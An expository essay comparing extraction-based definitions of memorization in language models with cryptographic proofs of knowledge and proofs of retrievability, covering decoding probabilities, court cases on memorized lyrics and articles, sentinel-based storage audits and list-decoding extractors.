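# Extraction-based definitions of memorization in language models, compared with proofs of retrievability

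## Recovery as the test of what a system holds

Proofs of retrievability and extraction-based definitions of memorization are two ways of establishing that a computer system holds a text. A proof of retrievability is a cryptographic protocol in which a storage server convinces a client, by giving short answers to challenges, that the client could get its whole file back. The definitions of memorization come from machine learning. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of documents how to continue text, and under these definitions it has memorized a passage from those documents if someone can extract the passage from it.

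In both cases an outsider cannot simply look. A server may compress a file, encrypt it or scatter it over many disks. A language model consists of millions or billions of numbers, its weights, and nobody can point to the ones that spell out a sentence. Both fields therefore define holding by recovery: the system holds the text if some procedure that works through the system outputs the text. (Comparisons between the two fields are original analysis here, except where a named source makes them.)

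Courts have faced the same question. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that on 11 November 2025 the court ruled that memorizing the lyrics inside the models was itself an act of reproduction. The court in effect applied the recovery test. In the translation given in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), it found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models" and held that it "can remain open how memorization works in detail". The ruling is not final, and the case overview *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists it as pending at the Higher Regional Court Munich. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* contrasts it with a UK ruling that AI models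 do not count as infringing copies, so European courts do not yet agree on the legal consequences.

### Proofs of knowledge

Cryptographers developed a recovery test well before anyone applied it to storage. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea of a "proof of knowledge" without formally defining it, and Bellare and Goldreich's *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (1992) gave the definition that became standard.

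A prover claims to know a secret, and a verifier checks the claim by exchanging messages with the prover. Both see a public string x. A relation R is a set of pairs (x, y) that defines which secrets count. Any y that R pairs with x is called a witness for x. For example, x could be two graphs (networks of points and lines) and y an isomorphism between them, meaning a relabelling of the points that turns one graph into the other.

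Under Bellare and Goldreich's definition, a prover "knows" a witness for x if there is an extractor, an algorithm that receives x, queries the prover and outputs a witness. Searching the prover's memory would not settle whether it knows a witness, since the witness could be stored there in any form.

Their example is a short protocol for two isomorphic graphs, G1 and G2:

1. The prover makes a randomly relabelled copy of G1, called H, and sends H to the verifier.
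2. The verifier picks 1 or 2 at random and sends the number back.
3. The prover replies with an isomorphism between H and the graph with that number, and the verifier accepts if the isomorphism is correct.

A prover that knows how G1 maps onto G2 always passes. A prover that does not know the mapping can guess in advance which graph the verifier will pick, build H from it, and pass half the time. Bellare and Goldreich call this chance of passing without a witness the knowledge error, κ(x), which is 1/2 here.

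The extractor can rewind the prover, which no verifier can do in an ordinary run. It lets the prover send H, sends 1, and keeps the answer, an isomorphism between G1 and H. It then rewinds the prover to the moment just after H was sent and sends 2. The new answer is an isomorphism between G2 and the same H. Following the first answer from G1 to H and the second from H to G2 gives an isomorphism between G1 and G2, which is the witness. Bellare and Goldreich formalize rewinding by letting the extractor query the prover from any earlier point in the conversation.

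Not every prover passes every time, and the definition ties the extractor's speed to how often the prover does pass. If p(x) is the probability that the verifier accepts, the extractor must output a witness within an expected number of steps of at most

f(x) / (p(x) − κ(x))

where f is a polynomial in the length of x. This is the notation of Juels and Kaliski, in *PORs*, the 2007 paper that carried the idea over to storage and defined proofs of retrievability. In words: the more convincing the prover, the faster the extraction.

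The graph protocol shows where the denominator comes from. Suppose a prover's answers are fixed once it has sent H. If it can answer only one of the two challenges for every H, it passes at most half the time. A prover that passes 75% of the time must therefore be able to answer both challenges for at least half of the copies it sends, so an extractor that keeps requesting fresh copies needs about two of them on average. At 51%, the guaranteed share of useful copies drops to 2%, and the extractor may need about fifty. At 50%, the guarantee disappears because a prover can pass that often by guessing. Repeating the protocol makes guessing much less likely to succeed. Bellare and Goldreich prove that m rounds in sequence reduce the knowledge error to roughly κ(x) to the power m, so a guesser has about one chance in a million of passing twenty rounds of the graph protocol.

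The sliding bound was the main repair in the 1992 paper. Earlier definitions required extraction only from provers with a "non-negligible" chance of passing, meaning one that shrinks no faster than the inverse of some polynomial in the input length. Bellare and Goldreich pointed out that a prover's chances can vary too erratically across inputs to be either negligible or non-negligible, and the earlier definitions didn't require extraction from such a prover. This gap matters when a proof of knowledge is one step in a larger protocol. Suppose Alice sends Bob a secret only if he convinces her that he already has it. Proving that Alice gives nothing away requires an extractor that works for every Bob who might convince her, including one whose chances are erratic.

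Bellare and Goldreich also limit what the extractor may have. It gets the public input, query access to the prover, and possibly a record of the conversation, but not the prover's private input or random choices, because the definition concerns the knowledge that the interaction demonstrates. *Classical proofs of quantum knowledge* (2020) separates this black-box setting from a white-box one, in which the extractor receives an explicit circuit that computes the prover's messages and may use the circuit in any way. Researchers who study language models face a similar choice between prompting a model and working with its weights.

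A single extractor must also work for every prover and every valid x, so hard-coding one witness into it does not satisfy the definition. But the extractor may be able to find a witness without using the prover. If the graphs are tiny, for example, it can try every relabelling. Extraction is therefore informative about the prover only when the witness is hard to find without the prover's help. The same problem arises with language models, because some texts are easy to guess.

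Later papers refined the definition but kept its basic idea, that knowledge is what an extractor can get out. The 1992 bound limits the extractor's average running time, while Goldreich's *Strong Proofs of Knowledge* gives a version that uses only machines with a strict time limit. In *On Probabilistic versus Deterministic Provers in the Definition of Proofs Of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich found a gap between formulations that cover provers with random choices and those that cover only deterministic ones, and showed how to close it in all natural cases.

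### How a language model produces text

In the machine-learning definitions, a language model takes the prover's role, and the data to recover is a stretch of its training text. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens, it computes a next-token distribution, which gives the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The starting text is the prompt, and the text that follows is the continuation.

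There are several rules for picking the token. Suppose that after "She opened the" a model gives "door" a probability of 0.5, "window" 0.3 and all other tokens 0.2 together. Sampling from the whole vocabulary produces "door" half the time. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it produces "door" every time. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and samples from those. With k = 2, the probability of "door" rises to 0.625 and that of "window" to 0.375. Real experiments use a larger k, often 40.

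To test for memorization, researchers usually split a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, prompt the model with the prefix, and check whether it produces the suffix. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) found that most researchers use 50 tokens for each.

The generation probability is the chance that the model, starting from the prompt, outputs exactly a given text. Because the model produces one token at a time, it is a product. For a text of n tokens y₁, …, yₙ,

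P(y₁, …, yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next correct token when everything before it was correct, and the product of these factors shrinks quickly. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 99%, the whole suffix has a probability of about 61%. At 90% per token, that falls to about 0.5%, or one try in roughly 200, and for 100 tokens at 90% it is about 0.0027%. To generate an exact 50-token suffix with high probability, a model must therefore assign almost every token a probability close to 1. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, argue that when this happens for training text, the model has almost always memorized that text.

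The decoding rule can determine whether a suffix counts as memorized. Greedy decoding always reproduces the suffix with probability 0.9 at every token, because no rival token can have more than 0.1, while sampling from the whole vocabulary reproduces it about once in 200 tries. If a suffix instead has 49 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.4, where some wrong token has 0.5, greedy decoding never produces it, but sampling does about one time in four. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys experiments in which greedy decoding missed memorized text, including one where random decoding nearly doubled the risk of leaks.

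A researcher with access to the model's next-token distributions can compute the probability of the exact suffix by running the model once over the prefix and true suffix together, then multiplying the probabilities of the suffix tokens. This avoids generating thousands of continuations. For a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues computed a probability of about 35% with Meta's Llama 1 30B. Someone sampling repeatedly from that prefix would expect the exact suffix about once in three tries.

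### Memorization and extraction

A model has memorized a specific training text when its weights encode that text. Extraction occurs when someone prompts the model and it outputs the memorized text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a memorized sequence as one to which the model assigns unusually high probability because information about the sequence is in the model, and treats extraction as the narrower phenomenon.

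*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), written for lawyers, defines memorization by recovery. A model has memorized a piece of training data when one can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. "Reconstruct" covers any means of getting the copy, including ones that bypass ordinary generation. The paper uses "extraction" for cases where a user intentionally makes the model generate the copy, and "regurgitation" for cases where the model generates it regardless of the user's intent. In their account, memorization happens during training, and regurgitation is a later symptom of it.

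Some people dispute that a model's outputs show what its weights hold. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it showed GPT-4 continuing *Times* articles for hundreds of words with few changes. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen went further and joked that a toothpick infringes too, because someone who measures its length in the right unit, converts the number to binary and translates that into English can find any article they like. By this argument, recovering a text from something does not by itself prove that the thing holds it.

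The joke identifies a real flaw in a careless recovery test, but it doesn't describe what happened with GPT-4. Reading an article off a toothpick requires measuring and translation instructions that already contain the article's content, so the person doing the measuring supplies the text. The *Times* prompts ranged from a sentence to several paragraphs, and the model supplied the passages that followed. Cooper and Grimmelmann add that a model, unlike neutral copying equipment, generates some outputs much more readily than others. They argue that extracted content must already be in the model's parameters: "There is nowhere else it could be." In other words, if neither the prompt nor ordinary predictability can explain a long exact match, the text must have come from the weights.

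Failure to extract a text does not show that the model hasn't memorized it. Extraction can fail because the model never saw the text, because it saw the text without memorizing it, or because it memorized the text in a form that the prompts didn't bring out. The failure alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so Cooper and colleagues do not treat it as evidence that a text was absent from training. Proofs of knowledge are one-sided in the same way. If a prover knows a witness but answers every challenge wrongly, then p(x) = 0, and the definition neither guarantees extraction nor implies anything about what the prover knows.

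Machine-learning researchers have not settled on one definition of memorization, as Satvaty and colleagues note. Recovery-based definitions include extractable memorization, where someone without the training data can make the model produce a training text, and discoverable memorization, where the model completes a training text from its true first part. Other definitions don't depend on recovery. Counterfactual memorization, which Xiong and colleagues class as influence-based, compares how a model does on a text when the text was in its training data and when it was not. Retraining a model for every text would take too much computation, so researchers train a smaller number of models, leaving out subsets of the data. A text can make a measurable difference on this test even if nobody can recover it from the model.

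## The 2007 definition: proving that a server still has a file

A client who pays for backup storage rarely reads the files back, so they rarely learn whether the files still exist. *Proofs of Retrievability via Hardness Amplification* (Dodis, Vadhan and Wichs, 2009) describes two ways a storage provider could exploit this. The provider could hide data loss after a hardware failure, since the client will probably never ask for the lost data. It could also delete rarely read files to save money.

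Juels and Kaliski compare storage with internet access, which customers test every time they go online. Customers of a backup service pay for retrieval but test it only when they need a file. A provider may also pass files on to subcontractors, and a subcontractor who knows that other copies exist may not bother to keep its own. Someone may want a particular document to disappear before a lawsuit. Files can also be lost through negligence. Juels and Oprea, in *New Approaches to Security and Availability for Cloud Data*, cite the T-Mobile Sidekick incident, in which a cloud provider lost customers' personal data.

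### Checking a file without downloading it

The client could download the whole file from time to time and check a digital signature on it, but for large files this requires transferring too much data to do often. A client that kept a copy could compare random pieces of it with the server's version. The problem is harder when the client has deleted its copy and keeps only a small amount of data.

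A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and in practice nobody can find a second file that gives the same string. Suppose the client keeps its file's hash and later asks the server for that hash. As Juels and Oprea point out, the server can compute the hash once, store it and throw the file away. Juels and Kaliski therefore start from a keyed hash, whose output depends on a secret key as well as on the file. The client picks a random key, computes the keyed hash before uploading the file, and keeps the key and the hash. To check the server, the client reveals the key and asks for the hash. The server could not have computed the hash before it had the key, so it still needs the file.

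This works, but each key is good for only one check, because the server can save the answer once it has seen the key. A client who plans 1,000 checks must therefore store 1,000 hashes. The server must also read the entire file for each check, so 1,000 checks of a 2-gigabyte file require reading 2 terabytes. An archive whose files are rarely or never read is not built for that load.

Spot checks take much less work because the client asks for a few randomly chosen blocks (short pieces of fixed size) and verifies only those. But they are likely to miss small damage. In an example from Juels and Oprea, a client that checks ten blocks of a million-block file has at most a 0.001% chance of noticing one flipped bit. One bit can matter a great deal. *Compact Proofs of Retrievability*, by Shacham and Waters, mentions a compressed file that is useless because it has lost its compression tables, even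 though most of it is intact.

An error-correcting code solves this problem by adding redundancy, so the client can rebuild the file after partial damage. Suppose the code can repair any damage to up to 10% of the blocks. The server must then damage more than 10% of the encoded file to destroy even one bit permanently, and ten spot checks will catch damage that large more than 65% of the time.

### Why ordinary proofs of knowledge do not fit

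Juels and Kaliski give three reasons why Bellare and Goldreich's definition of a proof of knowledge does not carry over to storage.

In a proof of retrievability, the server has a file and the client has secret keys, but they may have no common input to serve as the public string x, as the two graphs did in the isomorphism protocol.

There is also no natural relation between input and witness. The witness should be the file F, since the extractor should output F. But the client's input may be a random key that it chose without looking at F, and the same key could go with any file. The key therefore doesn't determine which file is correct, unlike a pair of graphs, which determines which relabellings are correct. The 2007 definition takes the correct file to be the one that the client originally encoded.

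A scheme can let someone verify a file without letting them extract it. Juels and Kaliski imagine a lawsuit in which one party must archive documents with a storage provider. The other side's lawyers want to confirm that the archive is intact, but they have no right to read it yet. They can receive the audit keys without the decryption key. An extractor then needs a secret that neither the server nor the auditor has.

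The server may hold an encrypted version of F that it cannot read, and the client may have deleted its copy. Nobody in the protocol then knows F in the everyday sense. The audits are supposed to show that the client, with its keys, could get F back from the server.

### The definition

A proof-of-retrievability system consists of six functions. The server runs only one of them.

| Function | Who runs it | What it does |
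|---|---|---|
| keygen | client | Generates a secret key |
| encode | client | Turns the file F into a somewhat larger file for upload and gives it a label |
| challenge | client | Produces the question for an audit |
| respond | server | Answers a question |
| verify | client | Accepts or rejects the answer |
| extract | client | Sends a series of questions and rebuilds F from the answers |

Audits and extraction both go through respond, so a server cannot tell from a single question which of the two is under way. Extract is also a working part of the system, and a client might run it. No one expects to run the extractor in Bellare and Goldreich's definition, which exists to make a mathematical statement. In *Proofs of Retrievability*, Bowers, Juels and Oprea describe a client that first tries an ordinary download, then tries to repair the downloaded file with the error-correcting code,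 and runs extract only if both fail. Shacham and Waters do not expect anyone to deploy such an algorithm in outsourced storage, and they leave it out of the specification of their schemes and use it only in the proofs.

To define security, Juels and Kaliski imagine a game against a dishonest server, the adversary, which comes in two parts.

The first part, "setup", can make up files and have the client encode them, request audits, see whether the client accepts its answers, and watch the client extract files. It can base each step on the results of earlier ones. At the end, it chooses one file that the client has encoded and builds an archive for it, perhaps with pieces missing or altered. Setup includes any audits before this point, so the definition covers a server that has analyzed the client's questions for years.

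The second part, "respond", is that archive. It takes a question and returns an answer, and it does nothing else. Juels and Kaliski then ask two things about it:

- How likely is the client to accept its answer in an audit? Call this probability S_audit.
- How likely is extract to output the correct file when it can put any questions it likes to the archive? Call this S_extract.

A bad outcome is an archive that does well in audits but from which the client cannot reliably recover the file. The system is a (ρ, λ)-valid proof of retrievability if, for every adversary that runs in polynomial time,

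Pr[ S_audit ≥ λ and S_extract < 1 − ζ ] ≤ ρ

where ζ is negligible in the security parameter (roughly, the key length). In words: with probability at most ρ does setup produce a server that passes an audit with probability at least λ while extraction fails more than negligibly often.

This formula has two layers of probability. S_audit and S_extract describe one finished archive. The outer probability, which ρ limits, covers everything random that happened while the adversary was building that archive, including the client's choice of keys. An adversary that deletes blocks blindly might by chance hit exactly the ones the client cannot do without, and ρ caps the probability of this. Bellare and Goldreich's definition has no such allowance, because their extractor must work for every prover that does better than the knowledge error. Their definition also allows slower extraction from less convincing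 provers, whereas λ is a fixed threshold. The 2007 definition does not guarantee extraction from a server that passes audits less often than λ, but the client is protected because such a server will soon fail one.

### The sentinel scheme

The main construction in the 2007 paper relies on sentinels, which are blocks of random-looking data that the client hides in the file. The client prepares the file in four steps.

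1. **Error correction.** The client cuts the file into chunks and adds redundant blocks to each chunk, so that it can repair a chunk as long as only a limited number of its blocks are wrong.
2. **Encryption.** It encrypts every block separately. If one cipher block depended on its neighbours, a single damaged block could make others unreadable too.
3. **Sentinels.** It computes the sentinels from its secret key and a counter, and appends them. To anyone without the key, they look just like encrypted blocks.
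4. **Permutation.** It shuffles all the blocks into an order that also depends on the key, and uploads the result.

The client can now delete everything except the key and a counter of a few dozen bits that records how many sentinels it has used. To audit the server, the client uses the key to compute the positions of the next sentinels, sends those positions, and compares the server's answers with the values it recomputes. To extract the file, the client requests all the blocks, undoes the shuffle, removes the sentinels, decrypts the rest and corrects any errors.

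The sentinels don't depend on the file's contents, so a server that knew where they were could keep them, delete everything else and pass every audit. An audit is evidence about the file only because the server can't tell sentinels from data. If it deletes a fifth of the blocks, it will delete about a fifth of the sentinels. Each sentinel that the client requests then has about a one-in-five chance of exposing the damage, and the server would pass an audit of 100 sentinels about twice in ten billion tries. If the server flips only three bits, it will probably pass the audit, but the client can repair the damage.

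The encryption must therefore hide which blocks encode the file, even from an adversary that chose the file in the security game. This is a stronger requirement than keeping the contents private.

The permutation prevents the server from targeting a single chunk. The client splits the file into chunks because encoding a large file as one codeword is impractical. If the code can repair 16 wrong blocks per chunk, a server that could identify which blocks belonged together could make the file unrecoverable by corrupting 17 blocks in one chunk. With 16-byte blocks, that is 272 bytes out of some 2 gigabytes, and the server would not have to change any sentinels. After the permutation, the server can only corrupt blocks at random, so the attack succeeds only if at least 17 of them fall in the same chunk.

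Sentinels also run out, because asking for one reveals where it is. The server could then keep that block and delete others, so the client needs fresh sentinels for every audit and must decide before uploading how many audits it will ever want. Editing the file causes a similar problem. When the client changes a few blocks, the server learns that those blocks are not sentinels and can damage them with less risk.

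Juels and Kaliski sketch several variants to get around the limit on audits. In one, the client groups the shuffled blocks and attaches to each group a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the key can compute. The client can then check any group as often as it likes. With five 20-byte blocks to a group and 20-bit tags, the tags add 2.5% to the size of the file. Another variant keeps the limit but needs less storage for each audit. The client chooses the data blocks for each future audit in advance and stores one tag per audit on the server, whereas the sentinel scheme needs a separate sentinel for every query. The limit need not be a serious burden. Dodis and colleagues calculate that for a 1-gigabyte file, schemes with unlimited audits take up less server storage than the best limited ones only if the client wants more than 33 million audits, which is one an hour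 for 3,800 years.

To shorten its answer, the server could hash all the requested sentinels together and send back one short string, which the client could check just as well. But if extract receives only hashes, it is unclear how it could efficiently rebuild the blocks, unless one idealizes the hash function. Juels and Kaliski therefore prefer to combine blocks in a way that extract can undo by asking about the same blocks repeatedly in different combinations. A proof of retrievability requires an extractor as well as a good check. Ateniese and colleagues published a related kind of protocol in 2007, called provable data possession. Bowers and colleagues call it weaker because it specifies no extractor, so passing the check does not guarantee that the client can get the file back.

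### A 2-gigabyte file

Juels and Kaliski work through an example with a 2-gigabyte file, which is about 134 million blocks of 16 bytes. The client divides it into 601,874 chunks of 223 blocks and adds 32 redundant blocks to each, using a Reed-Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code. The client can then repair up to 16 wrong blocks in any chunk. The redundant blocks make the file just over 14% larger. One million sentinels add another 16 megabytes, which brings the total increase to about 15%.

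Suppose the server has corrupted 0.5% of the blocks, or roughly 772,000 of them. Is the file still recoverable? The corrupted blocks are scattered over the chunks at random, and the average chunk contains no more than μ ≈ 1.29 of them. The client loses the file only if some chunk has 17 or more. Juels and Kaliski bound the probability of this by

C × e^(d/2 − μ) × (d/(2μ))^(−d/2)

where C is the number of chunks and d/2 = 16 is the number of errors that the code can repair. With the numbers above, this is 601,874 × e^14.71 × 12.41^(−16), or about 4.7 in a million. The chance that this server has made the file unrecoverable is below 1 in 200,000.

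The client will probably notice the damage anyway. It requests 1,000 sentinels per audit, and the probability that at least one answer is wrong is at least

1 − (1 − 0.005/4)^1000 ≈ 71%

The division by 4 allows for a server that answers unpredictably. Juels and Kaliski count a block as corrupted if the server returns it correctly less than three quarters of the time, so each query about a corrupted block has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the server. If a server has deleted 0.5% of the blocks and always gets them wrong, the division is unnecessary, and a single audit would catch the server about 99.3% of the time.

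With a 71% chance of detection per audit, the server escapes 12 audits in a row with a probability of about 0.29 to the power 12, or roughly 3 in ten million. This is below the one in a million that Juels and Kaliski state. At one audit a day, 12 audits take 12 days, and a million sentinels last for 1,000 days.

A server that does more damage is more likely to destroy the file, but also more likely to get caught. At 1% corruption, by the same formulas, the file has at most a 9% chance of being destroyed, and each audit has about a 92% chance of catching the server. At 2%, the first formula gives a number above 1, which guarantees nothing, but the server passes an audit less than 1% of the time.

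The scheme satisfies the definition whether or not the server has corrupted more than 0.5% of the stored data. If it has, it passes an audit less than about 29% of the time, which is below the threshold λ = 0.29, so it does not count as a bad outcome. If it has corrupted 0.5% or less, it may well pass, but the probability that the file cannot be recovered is ρ, or 4.7 in a million. The client therefore doesn't need to find out how much the server has corrupted.

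### A server that answers auditors and refuses extractors

All of this depends on an assumption about the archive in the second part of the game: it is stateless. It has no memory of earlier questions, and answering a question does not change it. For any given question, it has a fixed probability of answering correctly, no matter how many times the client has asked before. (A language model with fixed weights is in a similar position, since the same prompt always leads to the same next-token distribution.)

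Extract relies heavily on the server not remembering earlier requests. If a server returns the right block three quarters of the time and rubbish otherwise, extract can request the block repeatedly and take the majority answer. In the 2-gigabyte example, 1,800 requests per block bring the chance of a failure anywhere in the file below 1 in 2^80. If the server remembered earlier requests, all 1,800 answers might be wrong.

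The proof of the sentinel scheme needs a stronger version of the assumption, which Juels and Kaliski call block isolation. Within one audit, whether the server gets one block right must be independent of whether it gets the others right. For example, a server might have a 40% chance at each audit of answering everything correctly, and otherwise answer everything wrongly. It would pass 40% of audits, but majority voting would recover nothing because most of its answers for every block would be wrong. The 2007 proof excludes such servers by assumption, and Dodis and colleagues later proved an optimized variant of the scheme secure without that assumption.

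One objection to assuming statelessness is that any real server can count the requests it receives. In the example, an audit touches 1,000 blocks, while extraction touches more than 150 million. A server could therefore answer the daily audits perfectly for years, then shut down once the requests start to look like an extraction. The client would be unable to recover the file despite a long record of successful audits.

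Juels and Kaliski raise this objection themselves and call the possibility "quite real". They reply that no definition could rule it out. Unless audits and extraction look exactly alike, a malicious server can always stop cooperating when it recognizes an extraction, so any workable definition has to restrict the server's behaviour somehow. They define retrievability for a snapshot, which is the server's complete state at one moment. The extractor may rewind the snapshot, as Bellare and Goldreich's extractor rewinds a prover. They say this corresponds in practice to having "a memory dump or backup tape" from the server.

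I think this reply succeeds, but it narrows what an audit can prove.

 

A passed audit is evidence that the server holds the data in a form from which someone with the client's keys could rebuild the file, but not that the server will hand the data over. Knowing that the file is there is therefore much more useful to a client who can seize the machine or get a court order for its contents than to one whose provider is holding the file to ransom. Juels and Kaliski accept this limit and describe their guarantee as the strongest possible "barring changes in prover behavior".

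This limit matters little for many providers. Juels and Oprea mostly have in mind companies that cut corners to save money but don't want to harm their customers. Such a company has a motive to delete data, but not to pay to store it and then refuse to return it. Juels and Kaliski even consider their definition stronger than necessary for these cases, and they offer a weaker one for an "erasing" adversary, which either answers correctly or does not answer at all. A client can also use the weaker definition to check service quality, by treating any block that arrives later than the contract allows as missing.

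Later definitions kept the snapshot and changed what the extractor may do with it. In Shacham and Waters's definition, the adversary provides a description of the program that will answer the audits, and the extractor can run and rewind this program freely. *Dynamic proofs of retrievability with low server storage* (2020), which deals with files that change, lets the extractor rewind the server to its state before a passed audit, but use only the transcripts of successful audits and not the server's complete state. The extractor must therefore be able to rebuild the file from the answers the server gives when it passes, and it is not enough for the file to be somewhere in the server's memory.

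Bowers and colleagues express the remaining restriction as a limit on the share of questions that the server answers wrongly when the client extracts the file. They call this restriction fundamental to all proofs of retrievability. A check at one moment also can't show how the server will behave the next day, since a server that is honest at first may turn bad later. They therefore propose spreading the audits out, for instance by sending one challenge every day. If a server began to answer 10% of challenges wrongly, it would have about a 1 in 200 chance of going undetected for the next 50 days.

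## How partly correct answers yield the whole file

A server may pass only some of its audits, perhaps because it has lost data or has an unreliable connection. A proof of retrievability can still guarantee that the client could recover the whole file from it. Shacham and Waters require extraction to work even on a server that passes only one audit in a million, so that engineers don't have to worry about whether a bad connection invalidates the guarantee.

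### The answers as an encoding of the file

Dodis and colleagues explain how this is possible by treating the server's answers as a damaged encoding of the file. The intact encoding is a list of every challenge the client could send, with the correct response to each. A server that answers only some challenges correctly provides a damaged version of this list, and extracting the file means decoding that version.

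Suppose a file consists of the numbers 3 and 5. The client appends their sum, 8, and stores all three blocks on the server. Any two blocks are enough to rebuild the file. Each audit asks for two blocks, so the three possible challenges have the correct responses (3, 5), (3, 8) and (5, 8). If the server answers one challenge correctly and ignores the other two, the client can still recover the whole file.

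Real lists are too long to write down. If the client stores a million blocks and asks for 100 at a time, there are more than 10^400 possible challenges. Nobody needs the whole list, because the server can produce any entry by reading 100 blocks. Paterson, Stinson and Upadhyay (2018), in *A coding theory foundation for the analysis of general unconditionally secure proof-of-retrievability*, point out that every proof-of-retrievability scheme produces such lists, even if its designers didn't have codes in mind. They call the set of lists for all possible files the scheme's response code.

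### Why counting lost blocks is not enough

In the basic scheme that Dodis and colleagues analyze, the client encodes the file so that any three quarters of the stored blocks are enough to rebuild it. This makes the file about a third larger. Suppose each audit then asks for 100 randomly chosen blocks. A server that has lost more than a quarter of the blocks passes only if all 100 are among those it still has. The probability of this is less than

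(3/4)^100 ≈ 3.2 × 10^−13

At one audit per second, such a server would pass about once in 100,000 years. A server that has lost a quarter or less may pass more often, but the client can still rebuild the file.

This would be a complete proof if every server ran the honest program on a damaged copy of the file. Each block in that copy would be either right or wrong, and the server would always return the same version of it. Naor and Rothblum used this model in 2005 for related schemes called sublinear authenticators. Juels and Kaliski's proof for the sentinel scheme relied on the block-isolation assumption, which, according to Dodis and colleagues, more or less limits the server to the same behaviour.

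However, a dishonest server can run any program. Suppose it responds only when the index numbers of the requested blocks add up to a multiple of 1,000. It passes about one audit in 1,000, but the calculation above does not apply to it, because nobody can sort its blocks into kept and lost ones. The server returns the same block in some audits and withholds it in others.

Shacham and Waters say the difference is that the extractor gets the server's memory in Naor and Rothblum's model and the server's program in a proof of retrievability. Another difference is that Naor and Rothblum's adversary must decide what to store before any audit, while a server in a proof of retrievability can first go through many audits and see which answers the client accepts.

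A server could learn from failed audits even if each client stopped using it after one wrong answer. Shacham and Waters point out that several clients might audit the same server without talking to each other, or several servers might hold the same encoded file and face separate audits. Whether the server sees audit results also affects which schemes are secure. Naor and Rothblum could use single-bit authentication tags because their adversary can't test forgeries. A server that sees the results could try a forged block with one tag and then the other to find out which the client accepts.

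### From passing audits to recovering the file

The proof must therefore start with an arbitrary program that passes with probability greater than (3/4)^100 and show how to extract the file from it. This is easiest if the server either answers correctly or doesn't answer. As in the 2007 definition, the extractor works on a snapshot of the server, so earlier questions don't affect later answers.

The extractor sends random challenges and saves the blocks from every answer it gets. As long as it has fewer than three quarters of the blocks, the probability that a new challenge asks only for blocks it already has is below (3/4)^100. If the server answers a larger share of challenges than this, some of its answers must contain new blocks. Let ε be the share of challenges that the server answers and n the number of stored blocks. Each challenge then produces at least one new block with a probability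 of at least ε − (3/4)^100, so the average number of challenges needed to collect three quarters of the blocks is at most

(3n/4) / (ε − (3/4)^100)

Once the extractor has three quarters of the blocks, the error-correcting code supplies the rest. If each useful answer yields one new block, extracting a file of a million blocks takes 75 million challenges when the server answers 1% of them, and 750 billion when it answers one in a million. These figures are pessimistic because an answer can contain up to 100 new blocks.

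The formula has the same form as Bellare and Goldreich's bound for proofs of knowledge. The pass rate ε corresponds to p(x), and the knowledge error κ(x) corresponds to (3/4)^100, the rate at which a server could pass with too few blocks to rebuild the file.

### When the server gives wrong answers

If the extractor can recognize wrong answers, a server that gives them is no harder to extract the file from than one that doesn't answer. In schemes with unlimited audits, the client attaches authentication tags to the stored blocks, and the extractor uses them to check every answer and discard the wrong ones. In schemes with a limited number of audits, the client can usually check only the answers to challenges it prepared before uploading the file. Extraction needs many other challenges, and the extractor can't tell whether the answers to those are correct.

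One way to recover the file is to find the one whose list of correct responses is closest to the server's answers. Paterson and colleagues show that this always succeeds if the number of wrong answers is less than half the smallest number of places in which any two files' lists differ.

In the example with the three-quarters code, two different encoded files may differ in only about a quarter of their blocks. If the client requests one block per challenge, the server must therefore answer more than 87.5% of challenges correctly. If the client requests 100 blocks, the correct responses for two different files differ on almost every challenge, and the required rate falls to just over 50%. The client doesn't know the server's true rate, but Paterson and colleagues show how it can use standard statistical tests on the audit results to judge whether the rate is high enough.

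When fewer than half the answers are correct, the closest list may belong to the wrong file. In the small example, the correct responses were (3, 5), (3, 8) and (5, 8). Suppose the server also has a decoy file containing 4 and 6, whose sum is 10. It answers the first challenge from the real file and the other two from the decoy, which gives (3, 5), (4, 10) and (6, 10). The decoy matches two of these answers and the real file matches only one, so the extractor would choose the decoy.

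Dodis and colleagues therefore use list decoding, which outputs every file that matches at least a given share of the answers. In the small example, with a threshold of one third, it outputs the real file and the decoy.

With the three-quarters code and 100 blocks per audit, the list is also short. Two different files share fewer than three quarters of their stored blocks, because otherwise the shared blocks would decode to both files. The same answer can therefore fit both files for fewer than about 3 in ten trillion challenges. At most two files can each match 40% of the answers, because three would need 120% in total with almost no overlap.

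To choose between the candidates, the client keeps a short hash of the original file. It picks the hash function at random from a suitable family and keeps both the function and the hash secret, so the server can't design a decoy with the same hash. By the formula in Dodis and colleagues, a 1-gigabyte file needs about 28 bytes for the function and hash together to keep the chance that two given files collide to at most 1 in 2^80. Only the extractor uses this hash, not the audits.

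The server may be unable to tell which candidate is correct. Dodis and colleagues consider a server that has narrowed the client's file down to a small number, L, of candidates and picks one at random for each audit. It passes with probability 1/L. The client can still recover the file, because the secret hash identifies the correct candidate.

### Finding the candidates efficiently

The extractor could find the candidates by trying every possible file, but this would take far too long. Dodis and colleagues found a faster method using direct product theorems from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. These theorems concern the difficulty of solving many instances of a problem at once. Roughly, if no program can solve more than 75% of random instances, then a slightly weaker program can't solve 100 independent instances together with probability much higher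 than (3/4)^100. Researchers call this hardness amplification, because it turns a moderately hard problem into an extremely hard one.

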